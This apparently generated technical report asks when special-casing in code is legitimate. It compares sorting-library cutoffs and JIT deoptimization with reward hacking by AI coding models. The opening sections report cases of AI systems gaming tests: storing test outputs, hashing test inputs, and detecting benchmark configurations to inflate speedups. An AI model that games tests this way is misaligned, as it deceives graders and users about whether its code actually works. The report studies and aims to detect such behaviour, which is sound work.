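# Guarded fast paths with a correct general fallback as the mark of legitimate special-casing

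## What a guarded fast path is, and the criterion under examination

A guarded fast path is code that handles only some of a program's possible inputs, usually faster than the rest of the program would. At run time, the program checks a condition, called the guard, to decide whether an input can take this path. Inputs that fail the check go to the general path, or fallback, which is meant to handle every valid input. Guarded fast paths are common in working software. A sorting routine may switch to a simpler method for short lists, and a numerical library may keep separate code for particular array sizes.

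Programmers often create a fast path by specializing a program, which means producing a version of it for inputs of one size, shape, type or value. The specialized code is faster because it makes assumptions about its input, and it can fail when they are false. *Iridescent* (Anand, Garg and Kaufmann, 2025) gives the example of a network program that could process 99.999% of its packets with far simpler code, but that code breaks on the other 0.001%. The paper's framework generates specialized functions while a system is running and by default puts a guard in each. If the guard fails, the specialized function throws an exception, a small routine catches it, and the call goes to a saved copy of the original function. This takes some extra time, but the answer is still correct provided the program can undo whatever the specialized code had already done, which it can't if that code has sent a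 packet to another machine.

A programmer can also use this layout to cheat. If they know which inputs a grader will run, they can write a guard that picks out exactly those inputs and special code that returns the output the grader expects. This is a test-keyed branch, and it may look just like the sorting routine's cutoff, with a condition, some special code, and general code for the rest. One natural criterion for telling engineering from cheating is whether a correct general path still exists behind the guard, but this is harder to apply than it sounds.

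### How tests become scores

Programs now grade much of the code that AI models write, without a human reader. In the basic training method, as described in *ReSyn* (2026), each question comes with a verifier $V$, the model produces candidate solutions $a_1, \ldots, a_G$, and each candidate earns $r_i = V(a_i)$, which is 1 if the verifier judges it correct and 0 otherwise. Training then makes solutions that scored 1 more likely. A score that a program computes this way is called a verifiable reward. For code, the verifier usually runs tests, and it may also measure a speedup. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, lists three advantages: the score is the same every time, it takes almost no resources to compute, and flattery can't raise it, as it can with a judge trained on human ratings.

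*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) states that passing the public unit tests is necessary but not sufficient for correctness. A failed test is good evidence of a fault, at least when the test itself is right, but a pass means only that the tests did not find any of the faults they check for.

A reward hack is a way of raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) makes this definition exact in a small environment. The model has to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, but it can also edit the script that checks the result. The proxy reward is 1 when the script reports success, the true reward is 1 when the expression solves the original problem, and a hack is any attempt with proxy reward 1 and true reward 0. Outside such toy settings, the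 true reward is rarely this easy to compute, so definitions rely on intent instead. NIST, the US standards institute, said in November 2025 guidance that the validity of a measurement depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood.

Test overfitting occurs when a program fits the tests but not the task. *SpecBench* (2026) records an extreme case in which the coding agent Codex, asked to write a C compiler, produced a program that hashed the public test inputs and returned stored outputs without compiling anything. The usual defense is to withhold some tests until the code is finished. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) withheld a random 30% of the tests for each problem, up to a maximum of ten.

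However, a gap between visible and held-out results doesn't prove that a program hardcodes answers. Another program in *SpecBench* passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones because it was poorly designed, although it contained no memorized answers, and Khalifa and colleagues warn that ordinary bugs produce the same pattern. A program with hardcoded answers can also pass many of the held-out tests if it combines them with a general algorithm, which Gabor and colleagues note agents often do.

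### The general form

All of these programs fit one formula:

$$P(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } g(x) \text{ holds} \\ h(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $P$ is the whole program, $g$ the guard, $f$ the fast path and $h$ the general path. Let the domain $D$ be the set of valid inputs, and let the specification $S$ define the acceptable outputs for each input in $D$. The program is correct when $P(x)$ meets $S$ for every $x$ in $D$.

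Now split $D$ in two. Where the guard holds, $P(x)$ is simply $f(x)$. Everywhere else it is $h(x)$. So, as long as checking the guard always finishes and has no side effects,

$$P \text{ is correct} \iff \begin{cases} f(x) \text{ meets } S \text{ for every } x \in D \text{ where } g(x) \text{ holds, and} \\ h(x) \text{ meets } S \text{ for every other } x \in D. \end{cases}$$

The upper line means that the guard is sound, that is, it admits only inputs on which the fast path gives a correct answer. The condition places no requirement on how the general path $h$ behaves on those inputs, so $h$ could crash on every one of them and $P$ would still be correct.

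Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, use the same construction, in different notation, in a setting where that gap cannot occur. Their agents start from an existing reference implementation and write a faster function, together with a machine-checked proof that the two agree. An agent may write fast code for only one kind of input, such as sorted lists. It proves that the fast code matches the reference on that kind of input, then puts it behind a guard with the reference as fallback. The combined program matches the reference on every input, though it must evaluate the guard on each call. The fallback is always correct because the reference defines correct behavior. Most code comes with tests instead of a proof, and tests, as Ye and colleagues point out, establish correctness only on the inputs they contain. An agent that can see those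 inputs can store their outputs and be wrong on everything else.

### Three readings of the criterion

"A correct general path still exists" can mean at least three things, each stronger than the one before:

1. The existence reading: some general path exists. The program contains code meant for every valid input, whether or not that code is right.
2. The whole-program reading: $P$ is correct on all of $D$.
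3. The removal reading: $P$ is correct, and $h$ is also correct on the inputs that the guard takes away from it. The program then passes the removal check: delete the fast path and ask whether anything but speed changes.

These are candidates to test against cases, and published definitions mostly do not choose between them. *EvilGenie* comes closest to stating one. It counts hardcoding as a reward hack when the agent handles test cases in a way that "does not provide a general solution to the problem", which leaves open whether the general solution must also cover the hardcoded inputs. Anthropic's 2025 system card for its Claude 4 models describes special-casing as writing "insufficiently general solutions" to pass tests, but gives no rule for how general is enough. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) instructs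 a judge model to flag code that aims to pass tests "by means other than a correct general implementation", but a program can contain a correct general implementation and still pass the tests by other means.

The removal check compares $P$ with $h$, and the two could agree because both are wrong in the same way, so the removal reading also requires $P$ to be correct. They can also differ when both are correct, because a specification may accept several outputs for one input. Ye and colleagues mention floating-point results, where a caller may need only an answer within some tolerance. Deleting a fast path can then alter the last digits without harm, so the change to look for is an output that no longer meets $S$.

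### Four programs that count primes

One example task is to count the primes below $n$, for any whole number $n \geq 0$. The visible tests use $n = 10$, 100 and 1000, with answers 4, 25 and 168.

- Program A uses a simple loop for small $n$ and otherwise a sieve, which crosses out the multiples of each prime and counts what is left.
- Program B computes each answer with correct general code, stores it, and returns the stored answer if the same $n$ comes up again. Programmers call this memoization.
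- Program C returns 168 when $n$ is 1000 and otherwise runs a correct sieve.
- Program D stores all three test answers in front of a trial division, which checks each number for divisors one by one. The trial division stops one step too early, so it counts the squares of primes as primes.

All four programs pass all the visible tests. For $n = 500$ the right answer is 95, but program D returns 103 because it also counts 4, 9, 25, 49, 121, 169, 289 and 361.

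| Program | Existence reading | Whole-program reading | Removal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | admits | admits | admits, if the sieve also works for small $n$ |
| B | admits | admits | admits |
| C | admits | admits | admits |
| D | admits | rejects | rejects |

Program D is the easy case. Apart from its three stored answers, it is correct only for $n \leq 4$. Without them, it returns 6, 29 and 179 on the visible tests and fails every one, so its entire score comes from the stored answers. The existence reading still accepts Program D, which is a serious objection to that reading.

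The condition on program A matters because the removal reading can reject ordinary, decent code. A typical sieve sets up an array and marks positions 0 and 1 as not prime. For $n = 0$ those positions do not exist, and a careless sieve crashes. If the simple loop covers that case, program A is correct on every input but still fails the removal check, though few programmers would call it a cheat.

The criterion accepts program C, however, because the sieve still returns 168 if the branch for 1000 is deleted. The branch gains nothing if the score counts passed tests, but it gains a great deal if the score is a speedup measured at $n = 1000$, since returning a constant takes almost no time. Program C seems suspicious because of where its guard came from and why someone wrote it, and the formula has no term for either.

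Existing rules disagree about whether program C is a hack. Under the definition in *Countdown-Code*, with correctness as the true reward, it is not, because proxy and true reward are both 1. Yet the monitor that Khalifa and colleagues ran on ordinary coding problems flags any solution that copies specific values from the visible tests, as program C does. *TestJack* (2026), a work on auditing coding benchmarks, has auditors look for branches keyed on exactly the inputs the tests use, then change such an input slightly and rerun. At $n = 1001$, the rerun exposes program D, which returns 179, but not program C, which returns the correct value, 168. The judge instructions of Meek and colleagues flag branches that detect test inputs and return hardcoded outputs, but exempt memoization that leaves outputs unchanged, so they would flag program C and exempt program B. This report considers whether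 program C deserves the label after reviewing the evidence.

A real case falls between C and D. Anthropic asked its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 to write a function that integrates a formula over a range, and supplied four tests, one of which had a deliberately wrong expected value (0.152621, where the true integral is about 0.8427). The model wrote a working integrator but, when that test kept failing, made the function check for the four tests first and return stored answers for them. The general path is correct, but the program as a whole is wrong because the guard in the printed code compares only the text of the formula and ignores the limits of integration. It would return one third for $x^2$ over any range.

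### The kinds of evidence

Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PERFOPT-Bench*, a benchmark of AI agents that speed up existing software, found that they had to judge suspicious speedups case by case. They describe how to specify "when specialization is acceptable" as an open problem. Deployed software is a sensible place to begin, because sorting libraries, compilers that generate code at run time, numerical libraries and caches show which fast paths engineers accept when their work isn't being graded, and whether their general paths would pass the removal check. Failure reports show how guarded fast paths with general fallbacks go wrong even when programmers are honest, typically in code that almost never runs.

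Benchmark rulings are evidence about norms, because organizers may forbid a fast path even when the program is correct, and their reasons indicate what they think the score should measure. Differential testing means running the same inputs through two programs that should agree and investigating every disagreement. It can refute the whole-program and removal readings for a given program, and a proof can establish them, but neither method provides evidence about purpose.

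Audits and experiments on AI-written kernels, small programs that each perform one numerical operation, often on a graphics processor, can show how often test-driven special-casing accompanies wrong answers. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) reports a kernel for ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The test inputs were all positive, so when the kernel detected the test configuration, it returned its input unchanged, for a measured speedup of 374 times. Its fallback was a legitimate kernel that would have handled any input. The fault can also lie outside the fast path. In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), one kernel ran 36.5 times faster on the configuration the search measured but failed on a branch the search had never run.

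Theory identifies the limits of what we can infer from any score about a path that did not run. For example, tests at 10, 100 and 1000 cannot distinguish program C from program D. Adding a test at 500 does, but an author who knows about that test can store its answer too. Finally, labelling studies measure how people and model judges classify such branches. They can show how far a convention exists and how consistently graders apply it, but agreement among graders would not by itself make the convention a good one.

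## Sorting libraries: size cutoffs and worst-case fallbacks

Most programming languages come with a sorting function, and most of those functions combine several algorithms and use guards to choose among them. They make a good first case because sorting is easy to specify, the source code is public, and engineers have argued about it for decades.

### Why short arrays get their own method

Insertion sort takes elements one at a time and moves each left past every larger element before it. Quicksort picks one element as the pivot, partitions the array with smaller elements on the left and larger ones on the right, and sorts each side the same way. *Engineering a Sort Function* (Bentley and McIlroy, 1993), which describes a rewrite of the C library's sort, reports that on $n$ elements in random order, insertion sort makes about $n^2/4$ comparisons and a simple quicksort makes about $1.386\,n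 \log_2 n$.

Those formulas are poor approximations for small $n$. The exact averages are $n(n-1)/4 + n - H_n$ for insertion sort and $2(n+1)H_n - 4n$ for a quicksort that compares each element with the pivot once, where $H_n = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}$.

| Elements | Insertion sort | Quicksort |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 19.3 | 16.9 |
| 16 | 72.6 | 50.9 |
| 100 | 2,570 | 648 |

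Insertion sort is faster on short arrays because it has less overhead, not because it makes fewer comparisons. At eight elements, quicksort saves about two comparisons, but choosing pivots, running partition loops and making recursive calls usually takes longer than two comparisons. This matters for long arrays too, because quicksort keeps dividing them into short pieces.

### Introsort

In the worst case, quicksort's running time grows with $n^2$ instead of $n \log n$. This happens if every pivot is close to the smallest element, because each partition then removes only one or two elements. Musser (1997), in *Introspective Sorting and Selection Algorithms*, constructs sequences that cause this quadratic running time under a popular pivot rule, the median of the first, middle and last elements. Heapsort, which arranges the elements in a tree and repeatedly removes the largest, never takes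 more than order $n \log n$ time, but it is usually slower than quicksort.

Musser's introsort runs quicksort and keeps heapsort in reserve:

1. Set a depth limit of $2\lfloor\log_2 n\rfloor$.
2. If a piece is shorter than a small threshold, leave it for later.
3. If the depth limit has reached zero, heapsort the piece.
4. Otherwise lower the limit by one, partition the piece, and go back to step 2 for each side.
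5. At the end, run insertion sort once over the whole array, where every element is now near its final position.

In the worst case, partitioning takes at most about $n$ steps at each of at most $2\log_2 n$ levels. The pieces that go to heapsort don't overlap, so their lengths $n_1, \ldots, n_j$ add up to at most $n$, and heapsort's total time is at most $\sum c\,n_i \log_2 n_i \leq c\,n\log_2 n$. The whole sort therefore takes $O(n \log n)$ time.

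On random data, Musser counted almost the same number of operations for introsort as for plain quicksort. However, reaching the depth limit doesn't guarantee that the remaining partitions would be bad. Musser built "two-faced" sequences that begin with bad partitions and are random after that, so introsort switches to heapsort just when quicksort would have started to do well. The switch makes the sort slower, but the array is still sorted correctly.

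### Pattern-defeating quicksort

In *Pattern-defeating Quicksort*, Peters (2021) refines these guards in an algorithm called pdqsort. Rust adopted pdqsort for its standard library, and the sort in libc++, the C++ standard library of the LLVM compiler project, is partly based on it. The numerical cutoffs below come from the libc++ source code.

- **Short pieces.** Below 24 elements, the code uses insertion sort.
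- **Pivot choice.** Up to 128 elements, the pivot is the median of three elements. Above that, it is the median of three such medians, which costs more comparisons but tends to split the piece more evenly.
- **Apparently sorted pieces.** If a partition needed no swaps, the piece may already be in order. The code then tries insertion sort on both sides and usually gives up on a side once it has had to move eight elements.
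- **Bad partitions.** In pdqsort, a partition is bad if it leaves less than an eighth of the elements on one side. A counter starts at $\log n$ and drops by one at each bad partition, and when it reaches zero pdqsort switches to heapsort. It also swaps a few elements after each bad partition to break up whatever pattern caused it. Here libc++ differs, since it keeps introsort's plain depth limit.

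The insertion sort is a fast path that the program tries speculatively and can abandon partway. This is safe because insertion sort only rearranges elements within the piece, so the partly sorted piece is still valid input for quicksort. The program has nothing to undo, unlike the network program that has already sent a packet.

The one-eighth cutoff comes from comparing unbalanced quicksort with heapsort. If every partition puts a fraction $p$ of the elements on one side, quicksort is slower than with perfect halves by a factor of $1/H(p)$, where $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. Peters measured heapsort as roughly twice as slow as quicksort on shuffled data, so switching to heapsort starts to save time when $1/H(p)$ reaches 2, at $p \approx 0.11$. At $p = 1/8$ the factor is 1.84, which is close enough to 2, and a processor can divide by eight quickly.

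### Timsort

Tim Peters (not the Orson Peters who wrote pdqsort) designed Timsort for Python in 2002. It is a merge sort that finds or makes sorted stretches, called runs, and merges neighboring runs until only one remains.

Timsort scans the array from the left for runs, which are stretches that either never decrease or strictly decrease, and reverses the decreasing ones. If a run is shorter than a minimum length, Timsort extends it with insertion sort. That minimum is between 32 and 64 for long arrays, and arrays of fewer than 64 elements become a single run. The minimum depends on the array's length, because merging works best when the number of runs is a power of two or slightly less. For 2,112 random elements, Timsort uses runs of 33, which gives exactly 64 runs. Runs of 32 would give 66 runs and a lopsided final merge of 2,048 elements with 64.

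To merge two runs, Timsort compares their first remaining elements and takes the smaller. If the same run supplies seven elements in a row, Timsort starts galloping. It checks the elements 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on places ahead in that run, then uses a binary search to find how many it can copy at once. If galloping no longer saves time, Timsort returns to comparing one pair at a time and raises the threshold for galloping.

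The merge policy decides which neighboring runs to merge first. The original policy was meant to keep each waiting run longer than the next two combined, but researchers found in 2015 that the code did not always do so. CPython, the standard implementation of Python, replaced this policy in version 3.11 with the one from Munro and Wild's powersort. For each boundary between two runs, powersort expresses the runs' midpoints as fractions of the array's length and finds the smallest $k$ for which a multiple of $1/2^k$ separates them. Boundaries with a larger $k$ belong deeper in a balanced tree of merges, so powersort merges there first. Both policies produce the same sorted list, with equal elements in the same order, so the replacement changed only the running time.

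In Orson Peters's benchmarks, Timsort was fastest on every input with long ascending or descending runs. pdqsort came close on fully sorted arrays, but it can't use long runs inside an unsorted array.

### What each guard is for

The size cutoff and the depth limit both make quicksort pass a piece to another algorithm, but for different reasons. The size cutoff switches short pieces to a faster method. The depth limit (or the count of bad partitions) limits the worst-case running time by switching to heapsort, which is normally slower. In this report's terms, quicksort is the fast path and heapsort is the general fallback.

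Introsort mostly passes the removal check. Without quicksort, it becomes heapsort, which sorts everything correctly but more slowly. Without insertion sort, quicksort could handle the short pieces, also more slowly. The libc++ code passes less cleanly. According to its comments, the partition functions assume at least three elements, and separate code handles pieces of up to five. If someone deleted all the small cases, quicksort would receive pieces it was not written for. The careless sieve in the prime-counting example has the same problem, but here it occurs in a library that millions of people use. That counts against the removal reading, at least in its literal form, since any recursive sort needs some code for the smallest pieces.

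Deleting a fast path can also change the order of equal elements. Insertion sort keeps them in their original order, quicksort may not, and the C++ standard allows both. *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* (Kutenin, 2022) describes how, before replacing the sort, a team at Google shuffled arrays ahead of each call and found that a couple of thousand tests depended on how it ordered ties. Fixing them took about a year. Reordering ties doesn't violate the specification, so, like altered last digits in a floating-point result, it doesn't count as failing the removal check.

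Some guards in the same code do protect the output. One version of insertion sort omits the check for the start of the array. Peters found that this made sorting small integers 5–15% faster. This version works only if the element just before the piece being sorted is no larger than anything in the piece, so that the leftward search always stops. The library therefore uses it only on pieces that aren't leftmost. If that guard were wrong, the program could read memory outside the array.

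### A correct sort that was too slow

The depth limit is needed even if bad sequences are rare, because someone can construct one deliberately. Bentley and McIlroy described in a 1993 footnote how to do this for essentially any quicksort, and McIlroy published the full method in 1999. In this method, an adversary chooses the values while the sort is running. Every element starts out undecided, and an undecided element counts as larger than any decided one. When the sort compares two undecided elements, the adversary gives one of them the next smallest value.

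Suppose quicksort examines at most $C$ elements to choose each pivot. After $i$ partitions, only about $Ci$ elements have values, and all the rest have landed on the same side. During the first $n/2C$ partitions at least half the array is therefore still waiting, so the sort makes at least roughly

$$\frac{n}{2C} \times \frac{n}{2} = \frac{n^2}{4C}$$

comparisons. Random pivots don't help against an adversary that answers during the sort.

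In September 2014 Orson Peters ran this attack on libc++. LLVM's *libc++ std::sort has O(n^2) worst case, standard mandates O(N log(N))* (2014), the resulting bug report, gives 5,264,298 comparisons for 6,400 elements, against 244,850 for the GNU library, which used introsort. Doubling the array from 3,200 elements multiplied the libc++ count by 3.7 and the GNU count by 2.2. The libc++ count grew faster because its sort had no worst-case fallback. The code dated from when the C++ standard required order $n \log n$ comparisons only on average, and the 2011 standard made that a worst-case requirement. Peters attached a patch, but LLVM did not fix the problem until November 2021.

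For those seven years libc++ sorted every array correctly, using quicksort as the general path for long arrays, but it violated the standard's limit on running time. The library therefore passes the whole-program reading only if $S$ leaves out running time. For a sorting function, $S$ should include it, because the standard does and because anyone who can choose the input could use the slow case to tie up a server. A test that checks only outputs would never find the fault, and ordinary use barely revealed it. After the fix, Kutenin's team found that one in several thousand calls reached heapsort, with no statistically significant gain in speed.

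Cutoffs can also hide faults in a caller's code. C++ lets the caller supply the comparison function, which is valid only if it returns false when comparing an element with itself. Kutenin found many that broke this rule. The older libc++ used insertion sort for arrays of simple types with at most 30 elements, and the faulty functions worked on these. At 31 elements it switched to quicksort, and the program could crash. Some users had tested only short arrays, so their tests missed the fault.

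### How engineers choose cutoffs

Engineers find size cutoffs mostly by measurement. Bentley and McIlroy used insertion sort below 7 elements and their most elaborate pivot rule above 40. They tuned these cutoffs on their own machine and reported that the settings seemed robust, although a wider middle range was a few percent faster on some other machines. The original C++ sort stopped partitioning at 16 elements, and libc++ lowered its cutoff for simple types from 30 to 24.

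Measurements also disagree about which method to use below the cutoff. A sorting network is a fixed list of compare-and-swap steps for one array length. *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues, 2015) found that networks ran significantly faster in short sorts, although counts of comparisons and swaps predict no real advantage. The networks were faster because modern processors can execute several of their steps at once and avoid branches. Peters tried small networks in pdqsort and could not beat insertion sort. He suspects that insertion sort's small code size makes better use of the processor's cache.

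The choice of which inputs to tune for is also practical. Bentley and McIlroy at first refused to tune for particular kinds of input. They changed their minds after a user complained that their new sort had become slower on arrays with many equal elements, because "many users sort precisely to bring together equal elements". Peters similarly defends the check for sorted pieces by noting that sorted arrays are far more common in practice than chance would suggest.

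Respected engineers openly guess which inputs their sorting libraries will receive and write faster code for those inputs. Whoever wrote program C, which returns 168 for $n = 1000$, did that too. But a sorting cutoff covers a huge class of inputs, its benefit goes to users, and the fast code actually sorts. Engineers' acceptance of the practice is evidence of the norm, but it doesn't show which feature makes the practice acceptable, because sorting libraries have all of these features at once, as well as a general path that works.

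Bentley and McIlroy also tested sizes around their cutoffs. Their test program sorted arrays of 100, 1,023, 1,024 and 1,025 elements in many difficult patterns, relying on recursion to produce subarrays with sizes near 7 and 40. It compared the results with those of a trusted sort and found several bugs.

### AlphaDev

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind AI system that builds a program one processor instruction at a time. Its reward depends on whether the program gives the right outputs on test sequences and on how short or fast it is. The team used AlphaDev to find fast paths for sorting exactly three, four or five elements, translated them into C++, and got them into libc++.

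A reward based on tests and speed can encourage test overfitting, but when sorting three numbers, the tests can cover every case. Three numbers can be in only 13 orders, counting ties. A program that only compares and moves values treats all inputs with the same order alike, so passing a test for each order proves it correct. The team also trained AlphaDev on a routine that decodes integers in a Google data format. Those tests used 80 inputs that covered common cases, so passing them is much weaker evidence of correctness.

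One of AlphaDev's improvements is a small specialization. The standard three-element sort computes the minimum of $A$, $B$ and $C$ after an earlier step has already ensured that $B \leq C$. The minimum of $A$ and $B$ is therefore enough, which saves one instruction out of 18. The code needs no run-time guard because the earlier step always runs first. Mankowitz and colleagues report that the new routines made sorting up to 70% faster for five elements and about 1.7% faster for more than 250,000.

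Later work has made the discovery look less special. Kutenin, who examined the code before the paper appeared, attributed most of the gain to replacing branches with conditional moves and expected the saved instructions to make hardly any difference in benchmarks. Mankowitz and colleagues had also stated that no program shorter than 17 instructions can sort three elements. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) gives one with 14 instructions and another with 15, although the first uses a loop and the second a lookup table. Neri's plain C++ version was longer than AlphaDev's but ran 1.06 to 1.29 times as fast. *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (Ullrich and Hack, 2025) replaced the learning system with a systematic search that took about a hundredth of the time to find such routines, on an ordinary notebook computer. Ullrich and Hack also found a routine for longer arrays that is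 faster than the best previously known.

In *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance*, Aly, Jensen and ElAarag (2025) used AlphaDev's sorting networks for three to eight elements as base cases in ordinary merge sort and quicksort. They measured a 1.5-times speedup over classical quicksort on sorted arrays of up to a million elements.

In August 2024, LLVM's *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit* (2024) changed how libc++ selects its branch-free code but kept AlphaDev's shortcut. The project withdrew the change because it seemed to slow down sorting of small inputs. LLVM's *Reapply "Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit"* (2024) restored it in October because it had also fixed a slowdown on larger inputs. The restored version uses the shortcut for three and five elements, but only for numbers in contiguous memory with a standard comparison. All other cases use the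 older branching code.

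## Just-in-time compilers: guards and deoptimization

A just-in-time (JIT) compiler translates the busiest parts of a program into machine code while the program is running. Every major browser uses one for JavaScript. The compiler chooses its guards based on the inputs the program has received so far, whereas programmers choose a sorting library's guards before anyone runs it.

In a dynamic language such as JavaScript or Python, variables have no fixed type. The expression `a + b` might add two integers, add two fractions or join two pieces of text, so general code has to check which on every execution. *Correctness of Speculative Optimizations with Dynamic Deoptimization* (Flückiger, Scherer and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a short JavaScript loop that moves array elements by one place. Each pass takes 210 instructions without optimization, but only 13 if the compiler may assume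 that the loop is working on integers. The compiler usually can't prove this in advance, because the next caller can pass anything. Instead it speculates, generating the faster code anyway and protecting it with guards.

### One function through the whole cycle

Suppose a JavaScript program contains a function `add(a, b)` that returns `a + b`. The steps below follow SafeJIT, a small engine described in detail in Ebner (2026). The engine stores each value in 64 bits, with the type in the top 16, so a type check takes one shift and one comparison.

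1. The program calls `add(2, 3)` and makes many similar calls. An interpreter, which executes the program one instruction at a time, runs them and records that both operands of the `+` were small integers.
2. After 200 calls, the engine compiles `add`. Since the record shows only integers, the compiler emits a type check for each operand, a 32-bit addition, and a check that the sum fits in 32 bits.
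3. Further calls run this machine code.
4. The program calls `add("2", 3)`. JavaScript defines the answer as the text `"23"`. The type check on `a` fails, and the machine code jumps to a short exit routine.
5. The exit routine copies values from the processor's registers to the places in memory where the interpreter expects them, and stores the position of the failed instruction. This is deoptimization.
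6. The interpreter resumes at the `+` and returns `"23"`. It also records the new type, and the engine stops using the machine code.

If the program keeps calling `add`, the engine compiles it again. This time the record includes text, so the compiler emits a call to a general addition routine. By default, a function that has deoptimized eight times stays in the interpreter permanently.

The overflow check is an unusual guard because it examines the fast path's result. When the program calls `add(2147483647, 1)`, both type checks pass, but the 32-bit sum wraps around to a negative number. The check detects the overflow, and the interpreter computes 2147483648.

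After a guard fails, a JIT compiler continues from the failed instruction, or from an earlier point if nothing since then has had an outside effect. Restarting the function would be simpler, but the function may already have printed something or changed an array, and a restart would repeat that. *Iridescent*'s network program had the same problem when it had already sent a packet.

Execution can continue partway through only if the compiler keeps instructions for rebuilding the state at each guard. These can be more than a list of registers, because optimized code may have dropped some variables. In one of Flückiger and colleagues' examples, a variable always holds 32, so the compiler deletes it from the fast version. The guard's instructions still include that value, and deoptimization uses it to recreate the variable.

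The compiled code may omit cases the interpreter never encountered. If an instruction has no recorded types, SafeJIT emits only a jump back to the interpreter. On a prime-sieve benchmark, this raised the engine's speedup from 1.3 times to about 20 times.

### From inline caches to deoptimization

Most of this cycle is decades old. Smalltalk, an early dynamic language, treats even `3 + 4` as a message to an object, and the system must look up which procedure the object's class provides for it. Deutsch and Schiffman (1984), in *Efficient Implementation of the Smalltalk-80 System*, relied on the object at a given place in the code usually having the same class as last time. Their inline cache stores the last class and the address of its procedure where the call is made. If the object's class doesn't match the stored one, the system does the ordinary lookup. The cache was right about 95% of the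 time but made programs only about 10% faster, half the improvement they had expected.

Their translator also special-cased `+`. It emitted a check for two small integers, a native addition and an overflow check, followed by the ordinary message code in case either check failed. This is nearly the code from step 2 above, but with the general code right beside it, so a failed check needed only a branch.

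An inline cache with one entry does badly when types alternate. Suppose a program displays every shape in a list that mixes rectangles and circles. Hölzle, Chambers and Ungar (1991), in *Optimizing Dynamically-Typed Object-Oriented Languages With Polymorphic Inline Caches*, solved this by letting the cache grow. When the first circle arrives, the system writes a short routine that tests for a rectangle, then for a circle, and does the lookup if neither matches. Each new type adds a test, up to ten types in their implementation. The median speedup was 11%. The caches also recorded which types each call had received, and the median speedup was 27% when an experimental compiler used that record to recompile programs.

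The same three researchers introduced deoptimization as a debugging aid in *Debugging Optimized Code with Dynamic Deoptimization* (1992). Programs in their language, Self, were too slow without heavy optimization, but programmers want to step through the source code as written when they debug. Their system therefore rebuilt the unoptimized state of only the procedures the programmer was inspecting and left everything else running at full speed. Yee's survey of the technique describes how its main use later shifted from debugging to optimization. If a program can leave optimized code partway through, the compiler doesn't have to include the general code in the fast version.

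### What happens when a guard is missing

Guards take time, so compilers remove those they can show are redundant. If SafeJIT's compiled code checks that `i` is an integer before evaluating `i < n`, it does not need to check again before a later `i + 1`, unless the type of `i` could have changed in between.

Suppose a function checks that the global variable `a` is an integer, calls a second function, and then computes `a + 3`. If the compiler's analysis misses that the second function might assign to `a`, the compiler will wrongly remove the check before the addition. If the second function then stores the text `"2"` in `a`, the machine code in an engine that represents values as SafeJIT does will take the low 32 bits of `a`, which are part of the text's address in memory, and add 3. Unless the sum overflows, the program will continue running with a meaningless integer instead of `"23"`.

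The interpreter could still have produced the right answer, but the input never reached it. The consequences are worse when the code treats some other value as an array, because it may then read or write memory it should not touch. Attackers look for this kind of mistake. Ebner cites a Microsoft finding that about 45% of the security flaws catalogued since 2019 in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, were related to JIT compilation. Engineers look for such faults by running random programs (fuzzing), and researchers have tried to prove that they cannot occur.

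### What researchers have proved

Flückiger and colleagues built their proof around a small language called sourir, in which a function can have several versions. An instruction named `assume` lists the conditions that the optimized version depends on, the place in another version where execution continues if one of them fails, and a formula for each variable needed there. The proof carries two invariants:

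- **Version equivalence:** all versions of a function have the same observable behavior.
- **Assumption transparency:** at every `assume`, switching to the other version would be correct even when all the conditions hold.

If $C$ is any state of the program at an `assume` and $\text{deopt}(C)$ is the state after the switch, assumption transparency requires

$$C \approx \text{deopt}(C).$$

The symbol $\approx$ stands for weak bisimilarity. Two states are weakly bisimilar if the program can match every step from either state with zero or more steps from the other, with the same input and output, and the resulting states are also weakly bisimilar.

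Version equivalence does not imply transparency. Flückiger and colleagues describe a function that prints its argument $x$. One version has an `assume` that never fails, but its recovery formula sets $x$ to 42. Because the `assume` never fails, this version always prints the right value and is equivalent to the original. If it did deoptimize, it would print 42, which is wrong unless the argument was 42. It therefore meets the criterion under the whole-program reading but not under the removal reading.

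Transparency is useful to compiler writers even when the program never takes the exit. It lets a compiler add conditions to an existing `assume` without a new argument for correctness, since a stricter guard only sends more cases to code that already handles them. The compiler can also copy a condition from inside a loop to an `assume` before the loop, and so check it once instead of on every pass. The removal reading looked too strict for sorting libraries, where it ruled out harmless code for short arrays, but in a JIT compiler it describes a property that engineers want because they keep changing the guards.

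*Formally Verified Speculation and Deoptimization in a JIT Compiler* (Barrière, Blazy and colleagues, 2021) turns these ideas into a working compiler, CoreJIT, with a computer-checked correctness proof. CoreJIT first inserts instructions called anchors into a copy of the function. In the proof, an anchor may arbitrarily continue or return to the original version, and both outcomes must be correct. A guard that reuses the anchor's recovery formulas is therefore safe whether it passes or fails. CoreJIT deletes the anchors after optimizing.

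Let $B(p)$ be the set of possible behaviors of a source program $p$, including its input and output, and let $B_{JIT}(p, h)$ be the set when CoreJIT runs $p$ with the optimization heuristics $h$. The theorem states that for every $h$ and every $p$ that cannot run into an error,

$$B_{JIT}(p, h) \subseteq B(p).$$

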